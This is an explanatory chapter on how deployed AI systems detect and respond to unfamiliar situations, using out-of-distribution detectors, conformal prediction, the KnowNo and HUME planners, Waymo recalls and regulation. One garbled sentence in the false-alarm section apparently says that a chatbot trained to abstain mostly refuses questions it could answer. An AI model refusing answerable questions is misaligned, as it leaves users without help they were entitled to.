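A deployed system first has to notice that it does not know. It can then ask a person, gather more information itself, or use a *fallback*, a safe action for when it cannot continue normally, such as stopping or handing over to a person. The right choice depends on how much time there is, whether anyone has the answer, and how much harm each action could do. The triage program can usually pass a puzzling patient to a nurse, because the patient is already in a hospital and a short delay rarely matters. A car approaching a flooded road at 40 miles per hour has only a few seconds, which may be too little time to ask a person.

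### Scoring unfamiliar inputs

An *out-of-distribution detector* gives each input a score that should be higher for inputs unlike the training data, and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. The simplest version uses the classifier's lack of confidence in its best answer as the score, as Dietterich's group did to reject leaves and unknown insects.

Confidence leaves out useful information. A typical classifier computes a raw score for each category, then converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With two categories, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the raw scores. Scores of 9 and 5 give the first category a probability of 98.2%, and so do scores of 3 and −1. If familiar images usually have a top score near 9, the second image is suspicious, but the classifier is equally confident about both. The *energy score*, which Liu and colleagues proposed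 for this purpose in 2020, uses the raw scores *s*<sub>k</sub> directly:

E = −log Σ<sub>k</sub> e<sup>s<sub>k</sub></sup>

The energy is about −9.02 for the first image and −3.02 for the second, so a threshold between these values would flag only the second.

Other detectors measure how far an input is from the training cases, usually in the network's internal representation. The *Mahalanobis distance* accounts for how much each measurement normally varies and which measurements vary together. For example, a patient might have a temperature of 39.5°C and a pulse of 60. Neither reading is rare in a hospital, but fever usually speeds up the heart, so few past patients had both. A detector that checked each reading separately would miss this combination.

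A self-driving car also needs to identify which objects in a scene are unfamiliar. Mohan's vision systems label every part of an image or laser scan, with a separate category for unknown objects. To test the image version, Mohan kept some kinds of object out of training entirely. Some earlier tests were easier because the "unknown" objects could appear in the training images as unlabelled regions.

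The same approach can reveal a failing sensor. Mohan reports that leading methods for combining cameras with lidar can lose 5 to 16 percentage points on a standard measure of scene labelling when a sensor fails or drifts out of alignment. Mohan's 2026 system gives camera data less weight when it estimates that they are unreliable. It lost 1.2 points under sensor failures, compared with about 5 for a strong earlier method. Because the lidar supplies most of what the camera has lost, the car does not have to stop or ask for help.

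### False alarms and missed cases

Developers can set a detector's false-alarm rate using familiar cases alone, for example by choosing a threshold that 95% of them pass. They cannot use those cases to determine how many unfamiliar ones the detector will miss, because that depends on what the unfamiliar ones are. A program that reads chest X-rays should easily reject a photograph of a street, but it may accept an X-ray of a new lung disease, and that error is more likely to hurt somebody.

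When new cases are rare, even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms. If 30 of a hospital's next 1,000 patients have a diagnosis that is new to its records, a detector that flags 90% of these patients and 5% of the others will raise about 76 alarms. Only 27 of them will be correct. Similarly, most of the questions that a chatbot trained to abstain refuses can be complete.

An unfamiliar input can be harmless. A van painted in a pattern that appears in no training image takes up the same space as any other van, so a car should avoid it in the same way. A new problem that looks familiar is worse. If a new infection causes an ordinary fever and cough, every reading is well within the range of past patients, and a detector that uses only those readings has no basis for flagging it. A system can also fail on an input that really is familiar. Waymo's cars recognized stopped school buses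 and stopped for them, then drove on because of an error in a different part of the software.

A detector's score is only one piece of evidence. Whether a system acts should depend on how likely the action is to be wrong and how much harm the error would do, just as the threshold for answering a question does.

### Conformal prediction

A system can give a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, instead of one answer and an alarm. *Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing in the late 1990s, can do this with any classifier. Suppose the hospital accepts a 10% chance that the set omits the correct diagnosis, and has 99 *calibration cases*, patients with confirmed diagnoses whose records the developers did not use in training.

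1. For each calibration case, compute a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the program gave to the correct diagnosis. A high score means that the program considered the correct diagnosis unlikely.
2. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the score at position (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 90 as the threshold. If this calculation does not give a whole number, round up.
4. For a new patient, compute 1 minus the probability of each possible diagnosis, and keep every diagnosis for which the result is no higher than the threshold.

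Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.85. The program then keeps every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15. If it gives influenza 0.70, pneumonia 0.20 and everything else 0.10 in total, the set contains influenza and pneumonia. If it gives influenza 0.95, the set contains only influenza.

This works because, if all 100 patients come from the same source, the new patient's score for the correct diagnosis is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the patients' scores, ignoring ties. The set contains the correct diagnosis exactly when that rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90%.

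The guarantee holds even if the program is inaccurate or poorly calibrated. A poor program has to list more diagnoses to meet it, so the size of the sets shows how useful the program is.

The guarantee is an average over possible calibration cases and new patients. With 99 calibration cases, the true success rate typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points. It can also differ greatly between groups. If nine tenths of patients are adults, the sets could contain the correct diagnosis for 95% of adults but only 45% of children and still average 90%. The hospital could calibrate separately for children if it had enough confirmed cases.

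### KnowNo: asking when several options remain

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren et al., 2023) presents KnowNo, a method that uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot whose plans come from a language model should ask a question. In one example, a person asks a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter.

The language model first writes several possible next steps as a multiple-choice question, and KnowNo adds a "none of these" option. The model then gives each option a probability, and conformal prediction determines which ones to keep. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. If more than one remains, it asks a person to choose.

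Suppose the threshold is again 0.85, so the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.15. If the model assigns 0.55 to one bowl and 0.35 to the other, the robot keeps both and asks. If the model assigns 0.90 to one bowl, the robot picks it up without asking. A user who wants fewer errors can lower the error target from 10% to 5%, which moves the threshold to the 95th smallest of 99 scores. The robot then keeps more options and asks more often.

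Errors accumulate over the steps of a plan, so KnowNo calibrates on whole tasks. It scores each task by the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step.

The guarantee holds only if the new cases resemble the calibration cases. Suppose that next winter 5% of patients have a disease not among the program's possible diagnoses. The set can never contain the right answer for them, so the overall success rate falls from 90% to 85.5% even if the rate for all other patients stays at 90%. The procedure does not detect the change. The program may give one of these patients a single confident diagnosis, and a robot in the same position would act without asking for help.

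Rare cases that the hospital has always received do not break the guarantee, even if no earlier record contains that diagnosis. Such cases can appear among the calibration patients as often as among new ones, so the 10% error allowance already includes them. The guarantee fails when the source of cases changes. The hospital can recalibrate on recent patients, but only after doctors have confirmed their diagnoses.

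KnowNo's guarantee also depends on the person choosing correctly. If a tired user points to the wrong bowl, the robot will follow the instruction.

### HUME: testing a guess

Sometimes a system has nobody to ask, or the person it asks does not know either. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes HUME, a method for household robots that lack some of the facts they need. A language model guesses the missing facts, and the robot treats each guess as a hypothesis to check.

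A hypothesis can concern whether an object exists ("there may be a plate in the fridge"), what it is like ("the plate is orange") or what an action does ("pressing this button may turn on the kitchen light"). Each comes with a condition for checking it. To check for a plate in the fridge, for example, the robot must be at the fridge with the door open. The planner adds a large penalty to any action that relies on an unchecked hypothesis, so the robot usually checks first. If a check fails, the language model suggests something else and the robot makes a new plan.

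In one trial, the researchers told a robot to bring a zero-sugar drink to the table. It guessed that there was one in the fridge and picked up a drink there, but found that it contained sugar. It then searched the kitchen island, found the right drink and delivered it. In another trial, the robot had to turn off the living-room light. It pressed a switch, went to the living room, saw that the light was still on and tried the second switch.

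The method can also correct a wrong numerical guess. A robot had to set a microwave to 40 seconds and guessed that each press of a button would add 10. After one press, the display showed that the button had added only 5, so the robot changed its plan. If it had pressed the button four times, as its first guess implied, it would have set the microwave to 20 seconds.

Xiao and colleagues tested HUME in simulation and on five tasks in a real home, with three trials per task. Planners that kept track of which guesses they had not yet checked did better than planners that treated every guess as a fact. The real-world tests measured planning rather than the whole robot's reliability, because the researchers let the robot retry failed movements until they worked and put dropped objects back by hand.

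HUME has important limits. It records each hypothesis as true, false or unknown, with no probabilities, and plans as if each check will confirm the hypothesis. In the tiger problem, a planner that treated one growl as proof would open a door too soon. HUME also looks only for missing facts connected to the instruction. The instruction mentions sugar, so the robot checks for sugar, but nothing prompts it to check whether the drink has expired. HUME also assumes that every task is possible, so it keeps trying an impossible one until it reaches a fixed limit.

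Pressing the wrong light switch does no harm, but a car cannot safely find out how deep floodwater is by driving into it.

### What Waymo's recalls show about noticing and reacting

Some of the best field evidence on these safeguards comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, because manufacturers must report safety defects to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). A "recall" of Waymo's cars usually means a change to their software or to where and when they drive. The filings are Waymo's own accounts and cover only failures, so they cannot show how often the cars fail or how safe they are overall.

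On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be impassable and continued at reduced speed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood swept the car away, The Washington Times (2026) reported, but nobody was hurt. The car had detected the danger but not whether it could get through, so the failure was in its fallback. On faster roads, the software could respond to such water by slowing without stopping, which is suitable only if the water is shallow.

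The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. On the day of the incident, Waymo narrowed the cars' *operational design domain*, the stated conditions (places, weather, speeds) in which an automated system is meant to work. The new domain excluded times and places where fast roads had a higher risk of flooding. This protects a car even if it would respond badly to the water, but only where somebody has predicted the flood. When Waymo filed the report on 6 May, it was still developing a final remedy.

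NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six freeway incidents in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. Detection failed in these incidents, as the cars did not recognize ramp-closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. The closures were planned in advance, so the information existed but apparently had not reached the cars in a usable form.

On 18 May, seven more cars entered closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. According to the filing, the software may have failed to recognize the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. In the second case, better detection would not have been enough. On 8 June, Waymo decided to recall 3,871 vehicles, and by 29 June it had updated all its driverless cars. The new software recognizes construction zones better, gives them higher priority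 and slows the car if it may be in one.

Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn, eight times between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an account of the later filings in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. Waymo tightened its operating limits on 6 November, but three more cars entered a marked construction zone on 9 November. California then barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways across the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the new recall covered all 4,488 driverless vehicles. Nobody was hurt in the closed lanes. Road crews can close a lane with many different arrangements of cones, signs and vehicles, so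 these failures may form the kind of heavy tail in which each repair removes only some of them.

Waymo filed another recall on the same day over a memory problem. In May, a car stopped correctly at an intersection when a police officer signalled it to stop. Passing vehicles then hid the officer. When the way ahead looked clear, the car moved off without being signalled to go, and hit another vehicle that had been out of view. Tiền Phong reports that the software had not kept the officer's instruction in force while the officer was hidden. The car could not detect the officer's current signal, but it had enough information to act well. An agent with a correct belief state would have kept a high probability that the order to stop still applied, because passing traffic does not change the order. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November.

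### School buses and a wrong answer

In the United States, drivers must generally stay stopped while a school bus displays its flashing red lights or stop sign. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for school buses and then drove past them while the signals were still active. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a feature meant to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what others would do. The software then sometimes treated a waiting car as if it were in the bus's way and should move.

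The car had all its sensor readings and had recognized the bus and stopped, but it misjudged what the bus was about to do. The blocking feature had existed before without causing this behaviour, so an update to one part of the software had made another part unsafe. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. It installed a correction between 5 and 17 November 2025 and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December.

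The correction did not end the problem, and a later incident shows that asking a person can also fail. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop signs were still out. This account comes from the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The software had detected its uncertainty, waited and sent a sensible question, but the worker's answer was wrong, and the board has not yet said why.

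Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that the cars can reject such advice. The car in this incident did not, and *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report critical of the industry from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites the incident as a reason to doubt that this ability is a reliable protection.

How much a car should trust the answer depends on its own evidence and the harm of an error. Suppose it is 90% sure that the signals are active, and remote workers are right 99% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

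0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 8.3%.

The car should then keep waiting if passing an active bus is more than about 11 times as harmful as an unnecessary wait. With children crossing the road, the ratio is surely far higher. The car could ask a second worker, much as an agent in the tiger problem listens again, but the second answer adds little if both workers see the same unclear picture.

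On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the 2025 correction had worked, because most of the known incidents happened after Waymo installed it. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The lack of citations is only indirect evidence of improvement, since the first known incident in the 2025 filing did not lead to a citation either.

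### When many cars ask at once

On 20 December 2025, a power failure darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the outage caused "a concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation. The requests created a backlog, and this safeguard failed because the replies came too late.

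Waymo (2026) gave California's regulator more detail in a filing of 30 January. Some signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual number, and some cars stood at intersections waiting for replies. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, some of them due to ordinary traffic or other causes. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually continued by itself.

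The cars had correctly recognized the dark signals in the vast majority of cases, and their requests for confirmation were reasonable. But each car sent a separate request, and together these overloaded the people who could respond. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide at any time for some 3,000 cars. That may be plenty if cars need help at unrelated moments, but it is a much weaker safeguard if one event makes hundreds of them uncertain at the same time.

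A rough calculation shows how a backlog can develop. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once an hour, and 50 workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request. The workers receive about 13 requests a minute and can answer 100. If a power cut makes each moving car ask every five minutes, the fleet initially sends 160 requests a minute. Cars send no new requests while they wait, so the backlog stops growing when 300 cars are standing still and the other 500 are sending 100 requests a minute. Each car then waits three minutes for a reply, and more than a third of the fleet is blocking the road at any moment.

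These numbers are invented because the real ones are not public. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven driverless-car companies how often their cars need remote help, and all seven refused to say. Without that figure, outsiders cannot estimate how large an emergency the remote workers could handle.

More workers would help, and so would fewer requests. The cars were sending almost the same request hundreds of times, and much of the answer was a single fact, that the power was out in that part of the city. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives every car there this information and reduces the number of requests. It also has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. The old rule was a sensible precaution for a small fleet, and Waymo says it is adjusting it to the fleet's present size.

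Asking less also has a risk. A blackout marker indicates why a signal is dark, but not what is happening at a particular intersection. During the outage, police directed traffic by hand at some intersections. The collision with the hidden officer happened five months later at an intersection where police were doing the same, although accounts do not suggest that the blackout marker played any part.

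The triage program has the same weakness. On a normal day, a hospital may have enough nurses to see every patient whose case the program flags as uncertain. After a chemical leak, it may flag sixty patients in the same hour, when the nurses have the least time. Its designers should therefore estimate the peak number of flagged patients as well as the average, and decide in advance which ones the nurses should see first.

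### Why stopping is not always safe

Stopping can cause harm even though a stationary machine cannot run into anything, because other vehicles can hit it and it may block people who urgently need to pass. During the San Francisco outage, some Waymo cars stopped in the middle of intersections and other drivers had to swerve around them (Fortune, 2025). Emergency workers moved two of the cars by hand.

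Where a driverless car stops matters as much as whether it stops. It should stop before it reaches floodwater. If it becomes uncertain halfway across an intersection, it may be safer to continue slowly to the other side and stop there. Many driverless cars will try to reach a *minimal risk condition*, usually by pulling over, if they cannot contact a remote worker in time. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey points out that this assumes the car can pull over without help. A car that can no longer see the kerb may be unable to, so the fallback can require the information that is missing.

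A fallback that is safe for one car may be unsafe when many cars use it at once, because several cars waiting three minutes at an intersection can block a street. Stanford CIS describes images from the outage that show robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Clearing them may require moving the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Later that evening, Waymo came closer to what is needed by telling its cars to pull over and park, then returning them to its depots in groups.

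An earthquake could be harder for robotaxis to handle than the San Francisco outage, because it could cut the power and the mobile network together and block roads with rubble. The cars might then be unable to ask for help, pull over or drive back to a depot. Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argued after the outage that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). A developer would have to test this by disconnecting a whole simulated fleet at once. Testing one car at a time would not reveal cases where each car finds a place to stop that is safe only if the others do not stop there too.

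## Must a system be robust before it is deployed?

Koopman's demand that robotaxis prove they can cope with an earthquake raises a more general question about what developers should have to show before they put a system to use. The strictest answer is that robustness must come first. The argument for it has four steps:

1. Open environments keep producing cases that nobody foresaw.
2. A system that is not robust will fail on some of these cases, often without warning.
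3. Such failures do unacceptable harm.
4. Developers should therefore make a system robust before they deploy it.

Holder and colleagues come close to saying that military AI must be robust before it is deployed. They call the ability to recognize and act in novel contexts "essential" if AI is to be used widely in defence. Dietterich warned that AI was not yet robust enough for use in cars, surgery, power grids and weapons. Both claims are about wide or dangerous use, so neither implies that a program that recommends films must be robust before it is deployed.

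Good evidence shows that unforeseen cases keep arriving, though how often they do varies greatly between environments. Failure without warning is also well documented. For example, a classifier can give a confident answer about a disease that was not in its training data. But some new cases are harmless, and some SAIL-ON agents coped with changes they never detected. The claim about harm is the weakest of the four, because harm depends on what the system does, who checks it and what would happen without it.

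The conclusion also depends on what "robust" means. If it means handling every possible case, no system or person qualifies. If it means staying within a stated bound, somebody has to choose the bound, and most of the disagreement is about how strict it should be.

### Keeping unfamiliar cases out

Restricting a system's operational design domain can keep many unforeseen cases away from it. New United Nations rules on automated driving require manufacturers to describe this domain. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, the description must cover geographic limits, types of road, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. The hospital could similarly limit its triage program to patients aged 20 to 60 with a complete set of readings. A clerk can check both conditions at the desk, so the program would not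 assess other patients, such as toddlers.

Restricting a system to a domain works less well when conditions change after the system has started. A road can flood halfway through a trip, and the car must then notice that it is leaving its domain and find a safe way to stop. Both abilities are forms of robustness. A domain also describes only general conditions, so the car may still encounter something new within it, such as its first Onewheel on a dry road at noon.

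Designers also draw the boundary using the cases they have thought of. Waymo excluded fast roads at risk of flooding only after a flood swept away one of its cars.

### Cheap mistakes and human checks

If mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, waiting for robustness can do more harm than good. Suppose the hospital uses a program to sort messages about lost property. A message about an unfamiliar object may go to the wrong desk, where somebody forwards it. A year of tests to prevent this would cost more than forwarding the messages. But a mistake is reversible only if somebody notices it in time, and small losses can add up to a large one if the system repeats the mistake a million times.

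A person can also check the output before it has any effect. If a nurse examines every patient the triage program rates as able to wait, she can catch some of its errors. The program then doesn't need to be as reliable as one that sends patients home by itself.

Supervisors also miss errors, as when a remote worker wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions too readily *automation bias*. The nurse may become less careful after the program has been right for six months. The same ordinary fever that misled the program may also mislead her, in which case her check adds little. To measure how reliable her checks are, the hospital can insert practice cases with wrong verdicts and count how many she catches.

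Cars that drive themselves while a person supervises raise the same concern. In January 2026, delegates at the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) endorsed rules that let these cars do more of the driving. The European Transport Safety Council calls this technology "risky" in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door to risky* (2026).

### Waymo's crash record

Another objection is that we should compare a system with what it replaces. If the hospital's current triage misses 3% of urgent patients and the program would miss 2%, waiting a year for a better program means missing 50 more of every 5,000 urgent patients.

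The most extensive evidence of this kind comes from Waymo. On its Safety Impact page, Waymo compares its cars' crashes with those of human drivers over 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of June 2026. The miles come from Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The numbers of crashes below follow from the rates and differences that Waymo publishes:

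| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's cars | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | about 58 | about 3 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | −82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | −82% |

These figures include crashes that were another driver's fault. The reductions were largest in crashes between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 15 crashes with injuries against an expected 404. They were smaller in rear-end crashes, where it had 88 against an expected 169.

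Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA. It calculates the human crash rate from police reports and mileage in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. This weighting matters because human crash rates vary greatly by place. The human rate for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

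NHTSA estimates that 32% of crashes with injuries are never reported to the police, so Waymo divides the recorded human rate by 0.68 to account for them. Without this correction, the expected number of crashes with injuries would fall from about 1,024 to about 696, and Waymo's count of 183 would still be 74% lower.

Three serious crashes are too few to determine the rate precisely. If such crashes occur independently, a count of three is compatible at the 95% level with a long-run average of up to about 8.8 over the same distance. That would still be about 85% below the human figure.

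Waymo acknowledges several limits of its comparison. It covers no freeways and almost no snow, and it does not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night. The human benchmark covers all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. In other research, Waymo uses a stricter comparison with a driver who is unimpaired and looking at the danger. It cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive while unimpaired and attentive.

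The record also omits some kinds of harm because, to match the police data, it counts only crashes in which something touches the Waymo car. It leaves out cases where a car blocks an ambulance or passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. Together, school districts in Austin and Atlanta documented 25 violations involving school buses, according to The Straits Times.

Waymo's researchers developed the method and published it in peer-reviewed papers, and the underlying data are public, so others can repeat the calculation. Safety advocates have also questioned how the company presents its technology to the public, according to *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, a news report on the figures to December 2025. Waymo's announcement of the latest figures gives some grounds for this criticism. In it, Waymo calls the data "unequivocal" and states that at least 841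 people avoided injuries, but this number is an estimate that depends on the human benchmark.

The results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average human drivers on the streets where they operate. They weaken the claim that failures in unfamiliar cases do unacceptable harm, because the cars had fewer crashes despite such failures. They do not show that the cars are robust, because an average over ordinary driving reveals little about how the cars would perform in an earthquake, and the comparison leaves out the freeways where Waymo's cars repeatedly entered closed lanes. Waymo says the comparison is not meant to establish whether the cars are safe enough.

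### Learning from cases met in use

Developers may be unable to find some rare cases without deploying the system. By spring 2026, Waymo was providing over half a million trips a week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid*. If a situation arises once in a million trips, a fleet of that size would encounter it about every two weeks, while a test fleet making a thousand trips a week would take about 19 years. Kalra and Paddock's mileage calculation similarly implies that a small test fleet can't drive far enough to measure its death rate.

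Holder and colleagues describe how driverless-car companies use such cases. Many cars collect data, which developers use to retrain the software before sending out a new version. This can make the fleet safer, but it does not help the first car to meet such a case.

The public bears part of the risk of learning this way, including people who, unlike passengers, did not choose to take it. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo says that the car braked from 17 mph to below 6 mph before the collision, as reported in Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Because They Might Enter Freeway Construction* (2026). It says that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed. That may be true, but the child's family had not agreed to the risk. Two federal agencies have opened investigations.

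Learning by deployment also assumes that the lessons lead to repairs that work. NHTSA's school-bus inquiry is about whether one of Waymo's did.

Developers can get much of the information with less risk by deploying in stages. Waymo first drives a new vehicle model with a specialist on board. In new cities, it then carries only employees before opening to the public. In Houston, it opened the service to people on a waiting list in February 2026 and to everyone in August, after carrying more than 100,000 riders. Staging limits how many people are exposed to common faults, but it gives less protection against faults too rare to appear in the early stages.

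### One fault in every car

Human drivers make many of their mistakes independently, whereas cars with the same software can all have the same fault. In the flood recall, regulators estimated that every recalled vehicle had the defect, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026).

Suppose 4,000 human drivers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of driving into deep water during a storm. On average, four of them will. Now suppose 4,000 driverless cars share software that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a storm, and that when it fails, every car drives into the water. The average is still four cars per storm, but in 999 storms out of 1,000 no cars are lost, and in the other one the city loses the whole fleet. This fleet has about a 90% chance of getting through its first 100 storms without a failure, so a clean record over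 those storms would be poor evidence that it was safe.

Shared software also has the advantage that one correction can reach every car. Waymo installed its interim restrictions across the fleet on the day of the flood, which no authority could do with human drivers. Fast correction helps only if somebody finds the fault before it does great harm, so developers have to look for shared faults before deployment.

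### What Article 15 requires

The European Union's AI Act applies the strictest of its requirements for permitted systems to those it classifies as high-risk. Emergency triage of patients is on its list, so the hospital's program would need to comply. The European Commission's *Article 15* gives the text of the rule on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Developers of high-risk systems have to meet these conditions:

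- The system must reach an "appropriate" level of all three and perform consistently throughout its life.
- The instructions must state how accurate the system is and by which measures.
- The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. Developers may provide backups or a plan for failing safely.
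- If the system keeps learning during use, developers must limit the risk that its own biased outputs distort what it learns later.
- The system must resist attempts to manipulate it, for example by tampering with its training data.

Article 15 does not set a number for an appropriate level of robustness. The triage program's developers would have to decide how many urgent patients it may rate as able to wait, and under which failures and shifts. Article 13 requires the instructions to include the level of robustness that the developers tested. Article 15 also directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which could eventually make developers' robustness claims easier to compare.

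These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review (2026), the EU postponed them in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun. Stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and essential services, must comply from 2 December 2027. Those built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, must comply from 2 August 2028. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS, in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, both give these dates.

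Article 15 does not apply directly to driverless cars. The AI Act leaves road vehicles to the EU's separate vehicle rules. When the Commission revises those rules, it must bring them into line with the Act's requirements.

### Known and unknown hazards

A car can be dangerous even when nothing in it is broken, for example because its designers never considered how a Onewheel stops. The International Organization for Standardization addresses such hazards in ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles from 2022. It divides scenarios according to whether the developers know about them and whether the car's behaviour in them is hazardous:

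| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car stops at an ordinary red light | Developers have found that the car brakes too late for low sun behind a pedestrian |
| Unknown | A van has an unfamiliar pattern, but the car avoids it as usual | The car misjudges a new kind of vehicle that no developer has considered |

Developers reduce the known hazards by improving the car or restricting where it drives. They search for unknown hazards through analysis, simulation and varied driving, so that they can address those too. Under the standard, they must give evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, but they do not have to eliminate either kind of hazard.

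This is close to the argument for robustness first, but it limits how much robustness is required. It is hard to apply because nobody can count the unknown hazards directly. Good–Turing estimates help with rare cases from a stable source, and surprises found by an independent team help with others. An update can also make a known, safe scenario hazardous again, as happened with Waymo's cars and school buses, so developers have to repeat part of the work after each change.

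### Approval before use and recall afterwards

In the EU, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before a manufacturer may sell it. Under the rules for fully automated vehicles, which the European Union (2026) amended in March, approval authorities or their technical services assess the driving system against detailed specifications. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and as of March 2026 no federal regulation specifically covered automated driving systems. The federal safety regulator, NHTSA, relies largely on investigations, and on recalls when it finds a defect.

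Approval before deployment can prevent harm, but assessors can test only what they or the manufacturer have thought of. Approval also covers only the version they assessed, which an update may replace within weeks. Recalls use evidence from real failures, and they can be quick when the company owns every car. But they come only after someone has encountered the failure, and the first repair may not work. After the June recall over closed freeway lanes, Waymo's cars entered such lanes again in the autumn.

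Regulators can also limit where a system operates instead of recalling it. California barred Waymo's cars from freeways in November 2026 but let them continue on other streets. This power is useful because a fault on freeways is weak grounds for removing a service that seems to reduce injuries elsewhere.

The latest international rules require checks both before and after deployment. In June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. Independent auditors must check how manufacturers manage safety. Manufacturers must also show that their simulations are credible, and must monitor and report how the cars perform in use. The cars must record safety data.

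Before deployment, the manufacturer must present a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. According to a session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), the rules depend more on this argument and on later monitoring than on tests with pass marks. This approach suits unforeseen cases, since developers can prepare for a fixed test. But assessors then have to make a difficult judgment, and two authorities might reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

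People can disagree even about which cases are relevant. The organization Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users, and some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. The draft already listed animal behaviour as something a car should handle, and the experts agreed to discuss the proposal further.

The rules require a car to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, 2026). This is stricter than Waymo's benchmark of average human drivers, which includes drunk drivers. A fleet could have fewer crashes than that average and still make a mistake that no careful driver would.

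The regulation that covers type approval is unlikely to take effect before late January 2027. In its notification of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gives member countries six months to object, and the regulation takes effect after that unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News had expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote, which does not fit this timetable. A companion text covers countries that use self-certification, including the United States, but each must decide how far to adopt it. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy it into its own regulations.

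The FIA, which represents motoring organizations, welcomed the UN rules, but its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* describes them as the beginning of a framework, not "definitive validation" of the technology.

### A graded requirement

Supervision and stakes can be turned into a rough estimate of how much evidence a system needs. Suppose the triage program will assess 20,000 patients a year, and the hospital will accept an average of one dangerous error a year that nobody catches. The last column uses the rule of three:

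| Who checks the verdict | Highest acceptable rate of dangerous errors | Test patients needed without such an error |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 |
| A nurse who catches 40% of errors | 1 in 12,000 | 36,000 |
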